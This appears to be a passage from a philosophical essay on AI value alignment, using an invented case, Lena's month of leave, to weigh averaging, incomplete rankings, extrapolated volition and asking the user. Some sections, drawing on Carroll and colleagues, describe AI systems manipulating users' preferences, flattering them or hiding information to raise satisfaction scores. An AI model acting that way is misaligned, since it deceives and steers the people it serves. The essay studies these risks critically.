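Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, rejects this comparison because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions. In his example, Brown and Jones both predict what Ella will do from what they take her to believe and want. Their interpretations mostly agree, but sometimes only Brown is right and sometimes only Jones is, and neither can find a pattern in his mistakes that would help him improve. Suppose Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, Jones disagrees, and she does. Dennett thinks this need not mean that Brown understood her better. Jones can treat her suicide as noise, just as Brown does when he is wrong about whether she will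 order steak or lobster. They disagree about which of her actions are noise, and Dennett thinks there may be no "deeper fact of the matter" to settle the disagreement.

He thinks some interpretations are better than others. Someone who insisted that Ella didn't want to die might have to say that she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. When people can defend an interpretation only with stories like this, we can reject it.

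A system could have two models of Lena, like Brown's and Jones's interpretations of Ella. In one, she values her research most and takes weekends off out of guilt. In the other, she values her family most and works late out of habit. If the models predict her behavior equally well, their predictions give the system no reason to prefer one.

Schwitzgebel's account of in-between cases, like Dennett's view, allows more than one defensible way to score Lena's options, but for a different reason. Dennett thinks two interpretations may both fit a person well, while Schwitzgebel would say that neither fits Lena very well, because she has only some of the dispositions in each stereotype.

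### Would brain science settle it?

As a representationalist, Jerry Fodor would expect the brain to contain a clearer version of the pattern that errors and distractions obscure in people's behavior. If he is right, scientists might be able to find out which model of Lena matches the structures in her brain. Dennett replies that many small causes can produce an orderly pattern without any orderly process behind it. He argues that Fodor's view goes well beyond the evidence, but doesn't claim to have shown that it is wrong.

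The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to produce an account of the mind so much better than talk of beliefs and desires that we will give up such talk, except perhaps in daily life. This change would replace the question of what Lena values without answering it.

Brain research could still rule out some readings. Suppose it showed that Lena works late because of a routine that would continue even if she stopped caring about her research. This would count against the reading that she values research most. But brain research might instead show that she has strong motives of both kinds. We would then have to decide which of them count as her values, and theories of the deep self differ on that.

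A better theory of interpretation might also help, at least by ruling out absurd readings. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains, Lewis thought we should prefer interpretations on which people have natural beliefs, for example that things are green rather than "grue" (roughly, green until a certain date and blue afterwards). Lewis also wanted to rule out a basic desire for a saucer of mud. These principles count against a reading on which Lena values the opposite of whatever she pursues, but they don't help us choose between family and research, because valuing either one is natural.

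### Lena's month of leave

Suppose an AI assistant has to plan Lena's month of leave. The table gives invented scores for three plans under each reading of what she values.

| Plan | If she values research most | If she values her family most |
|---|---|---|
| A: finish her book | 10 | 4 |
| B: travel with her family | 6 | 9 |
| C: repair the garage | 0 | 0 |

Both readings put the garage last, but they disagree about the other two plans.

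The assistant could choose one reading. Dennett thinks an observer can choose between two equally real patterns on practical grounds. That seems fine for Brown and Jones, who only want to predict what Ella will do. But the assistant's choice would determine how Lena spends her month. If nothing about her favors either reading, how she spends it will depend on what the designers happened to choose.

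The assistant could use both readings by averaging them. Let *w* be the weight of the first reading and 1 − *w* the weight of the second:

score of A = 10*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 6*w*

score of B = 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 3*w*

A wins only if *w* is more than 5/9, or about 0.56. If the assistant just didn't know what Lena values, *w* could be the probability that the first reading is correct, and evidence could raise or lower it. But if no fact settles what she values, nothing about her makes 0.6 a more accurate weight than 0.5.

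With equal weights, B wins by 7.5 to 7, but this assumes that a point on one reading is worth the same as a point on the other. Lewis says that the zero and the unit for measuring someone's desires are arbitrary, so we could halve every score in the last column without changing what that reading implies about Lena. A would then win by 6 to 5.25.

We could try to put the two readings on a common scale by scoring the best plan on each reading 1 and the worst 0. With equal weights, B then wins by 0.80 to 0.72. But suppose Lena could also spend the month taking a course she doesn't need in another city. Before rescaling, the course scores 0 on the first reading, where it is as useless as repairing the garage, and −6 on the second, because it would take her away from her family. If we include the course and rescale, A wins by 0.83 to 0.80. The assistant would then tell Lena to finish her book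 instead of traveling with her family, just because she could also take a course that is a bad idea on both readings.

Averaging is less risky when the same plan comes out best under every reasonable choice of weights and units. In Lena's case, the result depends on the scale, so by picking a scale the assistant would also be picking her plan for the month.

### Acting only where the readings agree

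Economists have a similar problem when people choose inconsistently. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If Lena has never repaired the garage when she could have been writing or with her family, their criterion ranks both of those above repairing the garage. If she sometimes chooses writing over her family and sometimes the reverse, it ranks neither above the other.

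Under weak assumptions, these rankings are never circular. According to Bernheim and Rangel, no other criterion can make finer distinctions without sometimes overruling people's choices. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* also points out that the criterion doesn't require assumptions about people's underlying aims that we may be unable to verify. This is an advantage if some people have no definite aims.

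However, if Lena spent even one Saturday in the garage because she was too tired to write, the criterion no longer ranks writing above repairing the garage. Bernheim and Rangel admit that their criterion leaves some options unranked but say it can be refined in principled ways. We could ignore choices Lena makes when exhausted, but we would then have to decide which other conditions make a choice unreliable.

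Refusing to overrule choices also has a drawback. If an addict takes a drug whenever he can get it, the criterion implies that taking it is better for him, however much he hates his addiction. To give some weight to what people say, the assistant could instead look for agreement between the two readings in Lena's table. It would then rule out the garage and have an *incomplete* ranking of the other plans.

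Having an incomplete ranking is different from being indifferent. If Lena were indifferent between A and B, any small improvement to A would make it the better plan. Suppose her publisher offers a slightly larger advance, which raises A to 11 on the first reading and 5 on the second. B still scores 9 on the second reading, so the readings still disagree about which plan is better.

An assistant with an incomplete ranking has to be careful about changing plans. It might give up the improved version of A for B, since neither is better on both readings, and later give up B for the original version of A. Lena would then have lost the larger advance and gained nothing in return. The assistant could avoid this by remembering the plans it has given up and refusing any plan that is worse than one of them on both readings. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024)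 argue more generally that a rational agent doesn't need to rank everything on a single scale, and they suggest describing people's preferences with ranges or several numbers.

The assistant still has to decide what to do about the month. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider a rule that lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, whichever way we evaluate it. If Lena will repair the garage unless the assistant steps in, the rule allows both A and B. If she has already booked the family trip, the assistant may not replace it with A, because A would be worse on the second reading. What the assistant may do depends on what would happen without it. The rule is a sensible way to avoid harm, but it favors whatever plans people already have.

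### What would she want on reflection?

Lena might be able to choose if she knew more and had longer to think. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) based a goal for very advanced AI on this idea. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up together for longer. It would then look for desires that people would share. Yudkowsky's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that the AI should follow people's extrapolated wishes only to the extent that most people would want the same things.

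Yudkowsky's proposal is about humanity, but an assistant could apply it to one person, and sometimes this would solve the problem. If Lena learned that her publisher was happy to wait a year and that her son was about to leave home, she might clearly prefer the family trip.

In other cases, her conclusion might depend on how she reflected. Suppose she spends a week in the archives and then a week with her children. She might come away from the archives excited about the book and think about it at dinner. If she had started with her children, she might have found the archives lonely. Her preferences could therefore depend on which week came first. The assistant would have to choose an order, with no more basis than it had for choosing a reading.

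More reflection may not bring the two results closer together. In *CEV*, a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, one commenter writes, "The more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes." The assistant could limit itself to acting on conclusions that Lena would reach by every reasonable route, much as Yudkowsky requires agreement between people. But it might find none about her month.

Yudkowsky's formula is also not neutral between the readings. Lena wishes she were more devoted to her family, so a version of her closer to the person she wishes to be would presumably choose the trip. Huckleberry Finn wishes he could do what he takes to be his duty, so this part of the formula favors turning Jim in. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that Finn would see that slavery is wrong if he knew more. That may be true, but then the result depends on how the AI weighs knowledge against Finn's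 wishes about himself.

Economists have a less ambitious version of the same idea, called *preference purification*. They treat departures from standard rational choice as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes each of us has a rational agent inside, trapped in a psychological shell. If there is no such agent, we can remove every mistake from Lena's reasoning and still find no ranking of the book and the trip. Thoma (2020) considers this a powerful critique, which leaves economists with the problem of how to avoid paternalism when people choose differently in contexts that don't seem to differ in any relevant way.

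*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent. It distinguishes *procedural* rationality, roughly reasoning well, from *structural* rationality, roughly having attitudes that fit together. On the structural version, Lena's purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes were coherent. This avoids the odd psychology. But Lena could become coherent either by caring less about her research or by giving up the claim that her family comes first, and coherence alone doesn't favor either change.

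### Asking her

The assistant could ask Lena and let her answer partly settle the matter. Her answer could be wrong if she already had a definite preference, but if she has none, it may help to create one, because saying what she wants partly commits her to it. Suppose she says she wants to travel with her family, and then tells her children. She will probably start to look forward to the trip, and she might feel guilty if she spent it correcting footnotes. The reading on which she values her family most would then fit her better than it did before she answered. Asking also leaves the decision to her instead of to the designers.

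The danger is that whoever asks can steer the answer. The assistant could ask Lena, "Wouldn't it be wonderful to finish the book?" or "When did you last spend a whole month with your children?" She might sincerely give a different answer to each, and then begin to live up to whichever answer she gave.

Carroll and colleagues study how a system could come to influence people in this way even if nobody designed it to. In their model, the system's actions can change how a person evaluates things. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so he gives the first one a score of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one a score of 100. After three, his total is 100. A system that aims to maximize the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore do best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist whenever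 it has more than two steps.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such a system. They find that each one either risks bad influence or is too cautious.

| Which evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's evaluation at each moment | The system may gain by making her easier to satisfy |
| Her evaluation at the end | The system can ignore everything she objected to earlier |
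| Her evaluation at the start | She can't change her mind, and she may hate what she once wanted |
| The evaluations she would have had without the system | The system may still influence her, and it can't help her develop better preferences |
| Her evaluation at each moment, as long as the system doesn't change how her preferences develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her evaluation of the next step only | The system may use clickbait, which pleases her now and disappoints her later |
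| One evaluation that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide which one it is |
| Every evaluation, all of which must rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

In the third row, the system gains nothing directly by changing someone's preferences, but it can still be unsafe. Consider Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. A system that followed his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him after he had come to hate it.

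Carroll and colleagues think the second row resembles the usual way of training language models, in which people compare finished responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This training can reward a model for flattering people or hiding information from them.

Lena's assistant might have a similar incentive. Her final score is 10 if it steers her toward valuing research most and she finishes her book, but 9 if it steers her toward valuing her family most and she goes on the trip. An assistant that learned to maximize her final satisfaction would therefore learn to ask about the book in the more flattering way.

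Bob's case is easier to criticize because he starts out with a clear wish not to see conspiracy theories. Lena has no clear preference for the assistant to override, so she might never notice that it had steered her. The assistant could reduce the risk of steering her by describing both plans in equally attractive terms, changing their order, and asking again a week later. If her answer depends on the order, the assistant has learned that she is undecided. It should also make it easy for her to change her mind, for instance by booking refundable tickets.

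But we can't ask the assistant to avoid all influence. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. By this definition, even a fair question influences Lena if her answer commits her to something. They accept that people sometimes want to be influenced, for example by a teacher or a therapist. Lena might welcome a question that made her think and resent one that flattered her. They acknowledge as a limitation that their model can't directly represent a preference about how one's own preferences change.

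### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. They hold that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often in response to a particular situation, so a system shouldn't treat preferences as basic. They propose that each system instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects negotiate. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would try to do what a good assistant does.

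A good human assistant could help Lena without working out what she values most. He would leave out the garage, mention that she has talked about wanting more time with her family, and book whatever she decided. Roles can also explain why a personal trainer may reasonably hold the dieter to his resolution, while a waiter who refused to bring him cake would be interfering. We don't have to decide whether the dieter really wants the cake to explain this difference.

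Some of the difficulty returns when we try to state the standards. One person may think a good assistant reminds Lena of her family, while another may think a good assistant keeps his opinions to himself. If people can't agree, negotiation may produce standards too vague to guide the assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for it.

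*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up their criticism of preferences. It points out that common training methods rely on judgments that annotators made at one time, while users and the world keep changing. Standards for a role could also become outdated. An assistant that learned how a good assistant behaved several years ago might not behave as people now expect.

The paper also adopts Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that annotators who compare two responses are judging whether each is good of its kind more than reporting what the user wants. On this view, Anna and Mark could compare possible replies to Paul's message and choose the one a good assistant would give, instead of labeling what he really wants. They might both prefer a reply that asks Paul what he hopes for over one that tells him to leave his church group or forget his former boyfriend. Researchers could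 test this by giving the same messages to liberals and conservatives, asking some of them what the writer really wants and others which reply is better, and comparing how often liberals and conservatives disagree on each question.
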